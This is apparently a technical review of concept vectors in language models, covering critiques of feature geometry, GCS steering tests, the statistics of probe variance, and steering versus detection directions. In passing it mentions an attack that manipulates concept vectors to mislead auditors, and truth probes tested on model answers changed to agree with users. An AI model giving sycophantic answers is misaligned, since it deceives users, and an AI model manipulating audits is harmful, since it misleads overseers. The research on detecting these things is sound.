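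Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on two sets of categories that should not behave this way. One set consisted of emotions, including joy and sadness, which might be expected to point in opposite directions. The other consisted of five nonsense categories, each containing around a hundred unrelated objects. Both sets gave right angles like those for animals, and the nonsense categories also formed simplices. The patterns still appeared when the researchers replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones.

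They blame the whitening step that comes first:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, E[γ] is the average over the vocabulary, and Cov(γ) is the covariance. Whitening stretches and squeezes the cloud of tokens until it has the same variance in every direction and no correlations. This pushes the token vectors towards right angles with one another, whatever they mean.

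Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions, where they treat the whitened vectors as exactly perpendicular. They invent a hierarchy in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and a is a kind of blegg called a "lant". Suppose each token's vector has length 1 and the vector for "blegg" is the average of a, b and c. The paper prints the sum, but the first right angle requires the average. The dot product of "blegg" with "lant" is 1/3, and so is the dot product of "blegg" with itself. The dot product of "blegg" with the difference between "lant" and "blegg" is therefore zero, so the two are at a right angle, as with mammals and animals.

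Real vocabularies have more tokens than dimensions, so the angles cannot all be exactly 90 degrees. But random vectors in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. The simplices are also unsurprising, because a few points in that many dimensions are almost always the corners of a simplex.

One of the criticised authors replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique. The author conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones. Assigning tokens to concepts at random still produced right angles as long as the smaller concept's tokens also belonged to the larger one. When the authors estimated the two vectors from separate tokens, the right angles disappeared for random concepts and remained for real ones. The replying author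 also wrote that the critics had plotted joy and sadness without estimating a vector for joy, and that when this vector was estimated, the cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68, far from a right angle.

Some of the published geometry came from the method and some seems to survive a stricter test, but the original experiments could not separate the two.

The critique does not apply directly to GCS. Zhao and colleagues do not use whitening, and they report high similarities, whereas random vectors and whitening both produce cosines near zero. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also points out that Park and colleagues examined only the fixed unembedding vectors and single-token concepts. GCS uses activations from whole texts. An artificial pattern in GCS is more likely to come from the shared negative texts and prompt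 formats, which a control with random vectors would not reveal.

### Turning an angry review into a joyful one

To test steering, Zhao and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B chat to write an angry review of a named film in at most ten words. While the model was writing, they applied their blending rule, h′ = (1 − a)h + av, to the last token's activation at every layer except the first and last.

The experiments used nine values of a, from 0.038 to 0.080. The rule applies at thirty layers in a row, so even these small values have a large cumulative effect. At a = 0.064, whatever was in the activation before the first change has shrunk to 0.936³⁰, or about 14%, by the last one. At a = 0.080, it has shrunk to 8%. Each layer adds new information, but the intervention is still heavy, so it is unsurprising that the text often broke down.

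GPT-4o rated each review from 0 to 10 for joyfulness and, separately, for how repetitive or chaotic it was. Zhao and colleagues call the second score "coherence", which is confusing because lower is better, so "repetition" is a clearer name.

Zhao and colleagues compared GCS vectors from the five ranges with a single probe trained on all the data and with the mean-difference vector. The table below gives each method's best average joyfulness and the repetition at that same strength. The last two columns are simple averages of the joyfulness and repetition scores they published for each of the nine strengths.

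| Method | Best joyfulness (strength) | Repetition at that strength | Mean joyfulness, nine strengths | Mean repetition, nine strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCS, 1σ | 2.98 (0.064) | 4.86 | 1.76 | 4.82 |
| GCS, 2σ | 2.63 (0.059) | 5.85 | 1.92 | 5.32 |
| GCS, 3σ | 2.57 (0.064) | 5.63 | 1.88 | 4.92 |
| GCS, 4σ | 2.72 (0.074) | 6.80 | 1.81 | 4.85 |
| GCS, 5σ | 2.46 (0.059) | 4.77 | 1.69 | 4.81 |
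| Single probe | 3.02 (0.069) | 5.92 | 2.01 | 5.22 |
| Mean difference | 1.80 (0.069) | 5.44 | 1.33 | 5.07 |

Even the best average is only about 3 out of 10, so the typical steered review was not joyful, though some individual reviews were. One of the best from the 1σ vector reads "Creative writing, beautiful acting, fun movie." The example for the mean-difference vector soon degenerates into repeating the word "Good" hundreds of times. Zhao and colleagues don't give ratings for unsteered reviews, so we can't tell how much of the repetition score comes from steering and how much GPT-4o would give any ten-word rant.

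The published scores have no error bars. Every average equals a whole number divided by 48, 49 or 50, so GPT-4o apparently rated about fifty reviews for each method and strength. If it rated 49, the difference between 2.98 and 3.02 is a total of two rating points.

### Five ranges, almost one vector

To keep the experiment simple, Zhao and colleagues averaged the sampled vectors within each range and steered with the average rather than with individual vectors. But if the sampling is symmetric around the mean, the deviations cancel, so the average is almost exactly the mean of the Gaussian whichever range the vectors came from.

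If we average 1,000 sampled vectors per range and assume the spread found for "bird", the cosine between the 1σ and 5σ averages is above 0.999. The averaging divides the noise variance by 1,000. At 1σ, r falls from 0.051 to 0.00005. At 5σ, it falls from 1.47 to about 0.0015, even if the program picks every value within the limits with equal probability. The spread for "joy" may differ, but it would have to be far larger to change the conclusion.

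When Zhao and colleagues repeated the principal component analysis using the Gaussians' means instead of the averages of the sampled vectors, the plots were almost the same.

So the five GCS rows are close to five repetitions of one experiment, and the differences between them need another explanation. The model may have chosen words at random while writing, and GPT-4o may rate the same review differently each time. A tiny change in the vector can also change one word, which changes the rest of the review. The code may also not do what the paper describes. If it sampled only above the mean, for example, or applied a single sampled vector, the differences between the ranges would be real.

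If the rows are repetitions, their spread provides the missing error bars. At a given strength, the five GCS scores have a typical standard deviation of 0.28 for joyfulness and 0.56 for repetition. Two identical methods would then differ by chance by about 0.4 in joyfulness and 0.8 in repetition.

By that measure, 1σ is not better than the other ranges. Averaged over all nine strengths, it ranks fourth of the five for joyfulness. It has the highest peak of the five, but that comes from one strength, 0.064. There is also no good evidence that it beats the single probe, which scores slightly higher for joyfulness on average. The 1σ vector has a lower repetition score when each is at its peak (4.86 against 5.92), but that gap is only about 1.3 times what chance would typically produce.

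The mean-difference vector seems to have done worse. Its best joyfulness score is 1.18 below the 1σ vector's, about three times the typical chance difference, and it scores below the average of the GCS rows at eight of the nine strengths.

### How far the results reach

Zhao and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion. They write in their introduction that sampled vectors outperform those from other methods at producing desirable text while keeping it fluent. They acknowledge in their discussion of the results that the single probe has an effect comparable to that of the 1σ vector, and suggest that the probe may happen to lie within the 1σ region, but they still consider it less robust.

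We would expect the similar effect, because one probe trained on all the data and the average of a thousand probes trained on parts of it both estimate the same direction from the same texts. Zhao and colleagues built each vector from one set of reviews, so their experiment doesn't test the claim about robustness. To test it, a researcher would have to write several new sets of reviews, build both vectors from each set, and see which vector's steering results vary less.

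The researchers name three limitations. GPT-4o wrote the training texts because real text is noisy and good examples are scarce, but this may not work where no model can write good examples. They tested agreement with human expectations only for a hierarchy of concepts. GPT-4o also did all the rating in the steering test, and they say its ratings might be inaccurate.

The poor result for the mean-difference vector may also depend on how they scaled the vectors to "match the range" of the activation, a phrase they did not define. If it means the gap between the largest and smallest coordinate, then vectors with the same range can have very different lengths. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector whose coordinates are all at one extreme or the other is 32 times as long as a vector with a single non-zero coordinate. The same strength could therefore change the activation much more with one method than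 with another.

There appears to be no published replication of the GCS experiments on newer models, but Scherbakov and colleagues tested mean-difference vectors on three. They scaled every vector to a fixed share of the typical activation length and added it at one layer at a time, for every token of the response. A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept, whether it answered the prompt, and how fluent it was. They combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any score is low, so a response that only repeats "Good" would score low. At the best layer and strength, the average over 1,035 concept pairs was 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.18 for Gemma-2-9B. Their prompts were neutral, which makes the task easier than turning an explicit request for anger into joy. Still, mean-difference vectors steered these models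 across a wide range of concepts, so their weakness in Zhao and colleagues' test is probably not general.

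## What does the spread of the Gaussian measure?

The width of Zhao and colleagues' Gaussian mostly measures the uncertainty in a probe trained on 2,000 texts. The observed vectors differ because each probe is trained on a different sample of texts, and they differ less when the samples are larger. Zhao and colleagues instead assume that vectors further from the centre are less relevant to the concept. If so, the width would describe the concept itself, and a broad concept would have a wide Gaussian.

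### Why retrained probes form a bell curve

Wenkmann and Garreau worked out the distribution of retrained probes for the situation that TCAV users usually face. Examples of a concept are scarce (Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about fifty per concept), while random images are practically unlimited. They therefore keep the n concept examples fixed, draw N random examples, and train a penalised logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. Their theorem describes the weights w_N as N grows:

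√N (w_N − w_∞) → a Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance Σ.

As the number of random examples N grows, the weights approach a limit w_∞. For large N, their deviations from this limit follow a Gaussian with a covariance of about Σ/N, so using ten times as many random examples reduces the variance to about a tenth.

The proof starts from the fact that the gradient, a sum with one term per example, is zero once training has finished. Near the limit, the deviation w_N − w_∞ is approximately a fixed matrix times the average of the terms from the random examples. By the central limit theorem, an average of many independent terms tends towards a Gaussian, and its variance falls as 1/N.

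The theorem needs four assumptions. Some random examples must lie beyond the average concept example in every direction. The probe's constant term must fall at a rate that offsets the growing imbalance between the groups. Extreme activations must be rare, which holds whenever activations are bounded. Finally, the weights must converge to a single limit, which Wenkmann and Garreau call their central assumption. The theorem therefore assumes that the vectors converge, and derives how fast they do so and the shape of their scatter.

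The formula for Σ depends on the concept examples only through their number and average activation. The random examples vastly outnumber the concept examples, so the trained probe gives even a striped image a probability close to zero. Every concept example therefore has nearly its maximum influence on the probe's weights, and only the average of these influences matters. Fifty near-identical images of zebras would give the same Gaussian as fifty varied images of zebras, tigers, deckchairs and wallpapers if both sets had the same average activation. In this setting, the width of the Gaussian therefore gives no information about how varied the concept is.

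The width does depend on the random examples, especially on those that resemble the concept. Suppose that an activation is a single number, that the random examples follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, that the average concept example is at b, and that the penalty is negligible. The formula then gives a limiting weight of b and a variance of

(1 + b²) exp(b²) / N.

Moving the concept from b = 1 to b = 2 doubles the weight but multiplies the variance by about fifty, because very few random examples are close to the concept at b = 2. A wide Gaussian can therefore result just from having few negative examples that resemble the concept.

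### More texts, narrower Gaussian

GCS differs from this setting because Zhao and colleagues resample both sides, in equal numbers. The theorem does not cover balanced samples, so applying its 1/N rule to GCS is an extrapolation. For mean-difference vectors, however, the result is exact at any sample size. *Concept activation vectors* gives their covariance as

Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂,

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of the activations without and with the concept, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. Schnoor and colleagues also argue that the variance falls as 1/N for the usual kinds of concept vector when both groups are random.

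The spread of the mean-difference vector depends on how varied both the concept examples and the other examples are, and it shrinks as the number of examples grows. Suppose that joyful reviews have a variance of 4 along some direction and angry ones a variance of 2. With 1,000 reviews of each kind, the mean-difference vector has a variance of 0.006 along that direction, and with 10,000 of each it has 0.0006. Only the variance of 4 describes how much joyful reviews differ from one another, and it doesn't shrink as the researcher collects more reviews.

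The 1/N rule also tells us what should happen to the GCS vectors. For "bird", an average cosine similarity of 0.85 means that the total variance is 0.176 times the squared length of the mean. Doubling the sample halves this ratio to 0.088, so the average cosine should rise to 1/1.088, or about 0.92. This assumes that the pool of texts doubles too. If the pool stays at 5,000 texts per side, larger draws also overlap more, and the vectors converge faster:

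| Texts per side for each probe | Average cosine if the pool grows in proportion | Average cosine if the pool stays at 5,000 per side |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 (starting value) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2,000 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 4,000 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

In the last row of the right-hand column, every probe uses the entire pool, so all thousand vectors are identical and the Gaussian has no width. The concept has not become narrower, and the vector is still uncertain, because a different 5,000 texts per side would give a somewhat different vector.

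The overlap also matters for anyone who wants to use the Gaussian as an error bar. For mean-difference vectors, draws of 1,000 from a pool of 5,000 vary around the pool's own vector with four times that vector's sampling variance. The Gaussian's standard deviation is therefore about twice the sampling uncertainty of its centre. If probes behave similarly, the centre of the "bird" Gaussian should have a cosine of about 0.98 with the vector that an unlimited supply of such texts would give.

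Scherbakov and colleagues' story experiments allow a rough check of the 1/N rule on balanced samples in language models. Given their cosines for eight stories per side, the rule predicts 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, which is what they measured. For the two halves of their full dataset, it predicts about 0.98, slightly less than the measured agreement.

### Does the variance of probes fall as 1/N?

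Wenkmann and Garreau tested their result on image, tabular, text, and image-text models. The image models included ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with concepts such as "striped". The tabular model predicted incomes from census data, with "male" and "female" as concepts. For text, they used BERT and SmolLM2, a small language model, with groups of positive, negative, and neutral adjectives. The image-text models were CLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

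They varied N from 10 to 300. At each value they trained 50 vectors on different random examples and added up the variances of all the coordinates, and they repeated the whole procedure ten times. They then fitted a curve of the form a/N + b, where b is a floor that more examples do not remove. If the 1/N rule held exactly, b would be zero and the variance would fall by a factor of 30 between N = 10 and N = 300. The fitted curves for one layer of ResNet-50 and one of BERT give the following values:

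| Model and method | Variance at N = 10 | Variance at N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, mean difference | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| ResNet-50, logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| ResNet-50, support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |
| BERT, mean difference | 0.33 | 0.011 | 30-fold |
| BERT, logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.11 | 5-fold |
| BERT, support vector machine | 0.60 | 0.31 | 2-fold |

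A support vector machine, another linear classifier, relies mostly on the examples nearest the boundary. Wenkmann and Garreau describe all these results as consistent with a decline of roughly 1/N, but only the mean-difference vectors follow that rule closely. The theorem applies as N grows without limit, and 300 examples are fewer than the number of coordinates in most of the layers they tested, so the floors may well be temporary. GCS probes also have fewer texts (2,000) than weights (4,096), so the rise from 0.85 to 0.92 could be smaller in practice.

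The width also depends on the researcher's settings, so it isn't purely a measurement of the concept. In tests on the tabular model, a stronger penalty on the probe made the vectors less variable, and the choice of layer and the scaling of the activations also changed the variance. The random starting point of the training made hardly any difference, so most of the scatter comes from the sampling.

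### What resampling cannot reveal

Resampling only shows the effect of what changes between draws. If a researcher reuses the same concept examples every time, the spread leaves out the error from having only fifty or sixty of them. In the mean-difference formula, adding more random examples shrinks their term, Σ₁/n₁, towards zero but does not change the concept's term, Σ₂/n₂.

In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) compared mean-based vectors with vectors from support vector machines in eight image models. They kept 60 concept images fixed and drew 30 different sets of 60 random images. The mean-based vectors had an average cosine of 0.60 to 0.83 with one another, depending on the model. The support vector machine vectors had an average of 0.22 to 0.45 in the seven models where training finished in reasonable time. Both methods classified images about equally well.

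Part of the agreement among the mean-based vectors comes from reusing the same concept images. If the 60 "concept" images were a random selection with nothing in common, the difference between their average and the average of a random set would be pure noise. Half of this noise would be the same every time, so the vectors would still have an average cosine of about 0.5. If concept images and random images vary equally, a cosine of c with fixed concept images corresponds to 2c − 1 when both groups are new each time. This correction reduces 0.60 to 0.20 and 0.83 to 0.66.

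GCS avoids this problem because Zhao and colleagues draw new texts for both the positive and negative examples. But drawing more texts doesn't remove a bias that all of GPT-4o's texts share, such as the bad news in the negative examples for sports. Wenkmann and Garreau similarly point out that using more concept examples stabilises the vector but doesn't help if the examples represent the concept badly.

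The choice of negative examples is also partly arbitrary, and it influences a mean-difference vector as much as the choice of positive examples does. *Concept activation vectors* calls this dependence a potential vulnerability and demonstrates it with an attack on a small image classifier. The attack manipulates the concept vector to raise or lower the scores of chosen classes, which changes how important the concept appears to be for those classes. An auditor who looked only at the scatter under one choice of negative examples would have no reason to suspect the attack.

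The vector found for a concept can also depend on the dataset and the layer. Wenkmann and Garreau cite experiments by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), in which vectors for the same concept from different datasets could have a low cosine similarity. They also cite Nicolson and colleagues (2025), who found that a concept's direction changes from layer to layer, mixes with the directions of related concepts, and can depend on where in an image the concept appears. A Gaussian fitted at one layer with one dataset contains none of this variation.

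To measure it, a researcher could build the whole dataset several times, with different prompts, writers and negative texts. The total variance of the vectors is then

B + V/N,

where B is the variance between datasets and V/N is the variance from sampling within a dataset. Suppose that B is half the squared length of the overall mean vector and V/N is 0.176 times it. Two vectors from the same dataset would have an average cosine of 0.89, and two from different datasets only 0.60. With unlimited texts, the first figure would rise to 1, but the second would only reach 0.67. B is closer to what most people would want an error bar to include, and Zhao and colleagues' experiments provide no estimate of it.

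### Error bars for concept scores

A distribution that only measures sampling error is still useful, because researchers often report concept scores without error bars. If the concept vector w has mean μ and covariance Σ, the score h·w of a new text has mean h·μ and variance hᵀΣh. A score of 0.5 is very likely positive if its standard deviation is 0.25, but could easily be negative if its standard deviation is 1.

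The calculation needs the correlations that GCS discards. In the earlier example, half the probes are (6, −4) and half are (4, −6). For an activation of (1, −1), every probe gives a score of 10, so the variance is 0, but the diagonal covariance gives 2, which makes the error bar too wide. For (1, 1), the scores are 2 and −2, so the variance is 4, but the diagonal covariance again gives 2, which makes the error bar too narrow.

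Schnoor and colleagues apply this idea to TCAV. An image's sensitivity is the rate at which its zebra score rises along the stripes vector, and TCAV counts it as 1 if positive and 0 if not. When the sensitivity is close to zero, a slight change in the vector can switch the count between 0 and 1. More data does not prevent this for a concept with no influence, because the estimated sensitivity remains equally likely to be positive or negative.

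They replace the count with a probability. If S is the estimated sensitivity for an image and τ is its standard deviation, calculated from the covariance of the concept vector, the image counts as

Φ(S/τ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 is below x. Under the assumption that all true sensitivities were equally plausible beforehand, this is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A sensitivity of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.04 counts as 0.69, where TCAV would count it as 1.

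Wenkmann and Garreau noticed the same instability but recommend a different remedy. They split the available random examples into several sets, compute a TCAV score from each, and average the scores. When they divided 2,000 random images among more and more sets, the averaged score became steadily more stable. Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller sets give noisier vectors, which pull the average towards 0.5. Suppose the true sensitivity for an image is twice the standard deviation of the sensitivity estimated from a vector trained on all the data. Such a vector has a 98% chance of giving a positive sensitivity. With ten sets, each vector has ten times the variance, and the expected average for that image drops to 0.74.

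They recommend using all the examples to compute one vector and calculating its covariance. A flatter version of their formula has the same expected value as the split-sample score. Its variance is no higher, and is about a third lower when the concept has no influence. This supports keeping a distribution over concept vectors, but not necessarily training a thousand probes to get it. If the concept vector is a difference of means, a researcher can estimate Σ₁ and Σ₂ from a single dataset and divide each by its sample size.

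These error bars exclude dataset bias, as one of Schnoor and colleagues' experiments shows. They used photographs of birds with labelled attributes and a fixed image model, computed vectors for ten attributes from 40, 160 or 400 examples, and compared the scores with two reference vectors. The first is the difference between all photographs with the attribute and all those without it. Some species have an attribute much more often than others, so this vector may partly represent the species. If most of the birds with hooked beaks were hawks, for example, the vector for "hooked beak" would also mean "hawk". For the second, they compared photographs within each species and then averaged over the species.

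With more examples, the class scores varied less for every method, but the error of some of the smoothed methods rose slightly against the second reference vector. The vectors were converging on the first reference direction, and as the noise fell, the gap between the two directions became easier to see. The probabilities Φ(S/τ) did particularly well against the first reference, while the flatter version, whose probabilities are less confident, generally did better against the second. A 95% probability from such a method therefore applies to the direction that the dataset defines, which may differ from the direction the researcher meant.

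### Getting a stable vector for steering

Someone who wants to steer a model needs one good vector, so a smaller spread is better. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend mean differences with as many examples as the budget allows. In their tabular tests, this method gave the least variable vectors for any given amount of computing time. Schmalwasser and colleagues also found mean differences 46 times faster on average than support vector machines, in image models whose layers have hundreds of thousands of coordinates or more. In a language model with 4,096 coordinates, this speed matters less because collecting the texts and activations will probably take longer than fitting the probe.

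This advice concerns only stability, and a stable vector can still steer badly. Wenkmann and Garreau say that their analysis doesn't determine which method works best in later use. The mean-difference vector did worse than the probes in Zhao and colleagues' steering test, but that result is hard to interpret because the scaling is unclear.

Averaging many probes, as GCS does, also reduces the variance, but it can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having a limited pool of texts. For mean-difference vectors, the averaging is unnecessary, because the average of a thousand resampled vectors is almost exactly the vector computed from the full pool.

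Several of the researchers behind GCS have since tried to remove the noise from the data itself. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty of steering to random noise in the datasets used to train probes. The method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning, so the SAE can be used to separate the part of an activation that concerns the concept from the rest. The paper reports significantly higher steering success on a series of high-level concepts than the same methods achieve without this step.

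In principle, such a filter could remove a bias that runs through the whole dataset, which averaging cannot do. If the SAE has a separate direction for bad news, a researcher could leave that direction out. But a program that picks directions by how well they separate the positive texts from the negative ones would keep it, because bad news separates the two groups well in a biased dataset. The researcher would have to inspect the chosen directions, or test them on texts in which good news and the concept don't occur together.

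## What changes when Gaussians are fitted to the activations themselves?

If we fit one Gaussian to the activations of joyful reviews and another to those of angry reviews, we can calculate the best possible linear probe without training one. The probe's weights generally point in a different direction from the mean-difference vector, which explains why a vector that detects joy well can steer poorly.

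### The best direction for detecting a concept

Suppose that joyful activations follow a Gaussian with mean μ₁, angry activations follow one with mean μ₀, and both have the same covariance Σ. If the two kinds of review are equally common, a new activation h is more likely to be joyful when its Mahalanobis distance from μ₁ is smaller than its distance from μ₀. The logarithm of the odds is half the difference between the squared distances:

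½ [(h − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ₀) − (h − μ₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ₁)].

Multiplying this out produces the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. What remains is

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀) + a constant.

This is a linear probe with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), known as Fisher's linear discriminant. Under these assumptions, no other classifier does better. If the two groups had different covariances, the squared terms would not cancel and the best boundary would be curved.

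Suppose, for example, that there are two coordinates, the mean difference is (1, 0), and Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], so each coordinate has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The inverse of Σ is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] divided by 0.36, and multiplying it by (1, 0) gives w = (2.78, −2.22). The angle between w and the mean difference is about 39 degrees.

The probe gives the second coordinate a large weight, even though its average is the same for joyful and angry reviews. This is the tilt from the soundtrack example. If the first coordinate responds to both joy and talk about the soundtrack, and the second responds mostly to the soundtrack, subtracting most of the second from the first leaves a clearer measure of joy.

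We can measure the gain with the signal-to-noise ratio of a direction w,

s = w·(μ₁ − μ₀) / √(wᵀΣw),

which is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within a group. If the scores are Gaussian, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), a textbook result that Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use to analyse probes. The mean difference has s = 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. Along (1, −0.8) the gap is still 1, but the standard deviation falls to 0.6, so s rises to 1.67 and the AUROC to 0.88.

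Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that the two directions coincide if the cloud is equally wide in every direction. They also coincide if the mean difference lies along one of the cloud's principal axes. In this example, a diagonal covariance would give no improvement, because it would return the mean difference.

In practice, researchers have to estimate Σ, and the error from a bad estimate can outweigh the benefit of the correction. Schmalwasser and colleagues tried the full Fisher formula on several image models and found it slower and less accurate than their mean-based vector. Their sets of 120 images are far too small to determine a covariance for layers with hundreds of thousands of coordinates.

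### The best direction for changing an activation

The goal of steering here is to turn an angry activation into a joyful one. Adding (1, 0) to the average angry activation gives exactly the average joyful one. Adding (1, −0.8) also lowers the second coordinate by 0.8, even though joyful reviews have, on average, as much to do with soundtracks as angry ones. The result is at a Mahalanobis distance of 1.33 from the joyful mean.

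The problem can be worse in thousands of dimensions, because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ magnifies components along the directions in which activations vary least. In the example, the variance is 1.8 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1), and the probe's weight vector is within seven degrees of (1, −1). Pushing activations in a low-variance direction soon makes them unlike any that the later layers normally receive.

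Multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance gives Σ(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), which points in the same direction as the mean difference but is shorter. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that this also works with the covariance of all activations together. In principle, a researcher with only an ideal probe and unlabelled activations can therefore recover the direction of the mean difference.

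In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of vector on image classifiers. To get a true concept direction for comparison, they made pairs of images that differ only in the concept, such as a photograph of a skin lesion with and without a timestamp. The true direction is the change in activation from one image to the other. They also used hand X-rays with altered brightness and computer-generated birds with exchangeable parts.

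In every convolutional layer of VGG16, an older image classifier, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine were, but the weights separated the two groups of images better. The true direction was defined as the average change over many pairs, which is itself a difference of means, so the definition favours mean differences. It is still sensible for steering, where the researcher wants to imitate the effect of adding the concept to the input.

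Pahde and colleagues also retrained the classifiers to rely less on the timestamp. They measured success by the share of a classification that an attribution method traced to the timestamp's part of the image. In VGG16, this share fell from 62% to 26% with the mean difference, but only to 54–60% with four kinds of probe. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, no vector reduced it by more than three percentage points.

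The choice between the mean difference and a probe's weights also affects TCAV scores. In a two-dimensional test, Pahde and colleagues built a classifier that ignores the concept entirely. Its measured sensitivity to the concept was correctly zero with the mean difference, but with the probe's weights it could be positive or negative, depending on the direction of the unrelated variation. An error bar around such a score would be centred on the wrong value. However, Pahde and colleagues think that probe weights may be better for deciding whether a concept is present.

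### The same comparison in language models

Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between the two extremes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their formula is

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀).

A small λ gives a direction close to Fisher's, and a very large one gives the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, λ = 1 gives the direction (1, −0.4), which is 22 degrees from the mean difference.

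A direction can seem to steer better just because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, Sadeghi and Becker set each direction's steering strength so that all directions changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They used questions from TruthfulQA for truthfulness and Yelp reviews for sentiment.

At the main layer, the direction that detected a concept best was never the one that steered best, for either concept in any of the three models. Across ten layers, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best detecting direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, however, a direction part of the way from the mean difference to Fisher's steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used to find the direction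 matched those used for steering.

Sadeghi and Becker's results deserve more weight than Zhao and colleagues' steering test, where the mean difference did worse but the scaling was unclear. Sadeghi and Becker's results also raise a problem for GCS, because its observed vectors are all probe weights. Averaging a thousand of them removes noise but leaves any tilt they share, and the size of that tilt depends on the penalty.

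### Comparing probes by their scores

Covariance also matters when comparing two probes. Suppose that activations have a standard deviation of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, and that the two coordinates are uncorrelated. Probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine similarity of −0.98, so they seem nearly opposite. But the second coordinate varies so little that the two probes give almost the same score to every text.

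The Mahalanobis cosine similarity of two probes u and v takes this into account:

uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv)),

where Σ is the covariance of all the test activations. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts, which is 0.98 in this example. The formula uses Σ where the Mahalanobis distance uses Σ⁻¹, because u and v are weights and not points in the cloud.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used this measure to study why some truth probes work on new kinds of text and others fail. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish true from false statements in one domain, such as logic or fiction. They then tested the probes in the other domains and on lies, including answers that a model had changed to agree with the user.

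For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues compared the transferred probe with a probe trained on the target data. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity between the two probes predicted the transferred probe's AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. (R² is the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight line accounts for.) They attribute the difference to the shape of the cloud of activations. An activation in this model has 8,192 coordinates, but the data effectively vary in fewer than 100 dimensions. Ordinary cosine similarity gives the thousands of nearly constant directions as much weight as the directions in which the data vary.

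The later paper by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte repeats the test with a different split of the data and extends it to 24 datasets and two more models. They also computed the measure with a diagonal covariance:

| Model and task | R², full covariance | R², diagonal covariance | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.438 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.675 | 0.723 |
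| Llama-3.3-70B, general language benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.002 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.438 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.717 | 0.656 |

With a diagonal covariance, the measure is no better than ordinary cosine in four of the five rows, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the correlations. The measure here uses the covariance of activations, whereas GCS uses the covariance of probes, so we can't tell from the table how much GCS loses by setting correlations to zero. The table does show that correlations between coordinates can be too important to leave out for convenience.

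The straight line is largely a consequence of the mathematics. When the two groups are far apart along the best direction, the similarity between any probe and that best direction is approximately

s / √(4 + s²),

where s is the probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the target data. This formula and the one for AUROC both flatten out as s grows, at nearly the same rate. For s of 1, 2 and 3, the similarities are 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83, and the AUROCs are 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. Plotted against each other, these points lie almost on a line.

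The formula for AUROC assumes that the scores within each group are Gaussian, so Ying and colleagues checked whether their probes' scores were. Skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, was within 0.5 of the Gaussian value in 73% of cases. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, was within 1 of the Gaussian value in 79% of cases. Most of the very heavy tails came from the dataset of lies told to please the user.

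These figures describe one score at a time. A weighted sum of thousands of coordinates often looks Gaussian even when the full cloud of activations isn't, so the figures are little evidence that activations for a concept such as joy form a Gaussian cloud. The AUROC prediction doesn't depend on the cloud being Gaussian, because in simulations the line stayed nearly straight even for clearly non-Gaussian scores.

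The measure is better at explaining transfer failures than at predicting them. It needs a probe trained on labelled examples from the target dataset, and anyone who has those examples can test the old probe on them directly. The measure also worked less well when Ying and colleagues replaced trained probes with mean-difference vectors, with R² falling from 0.98 to 0.79.

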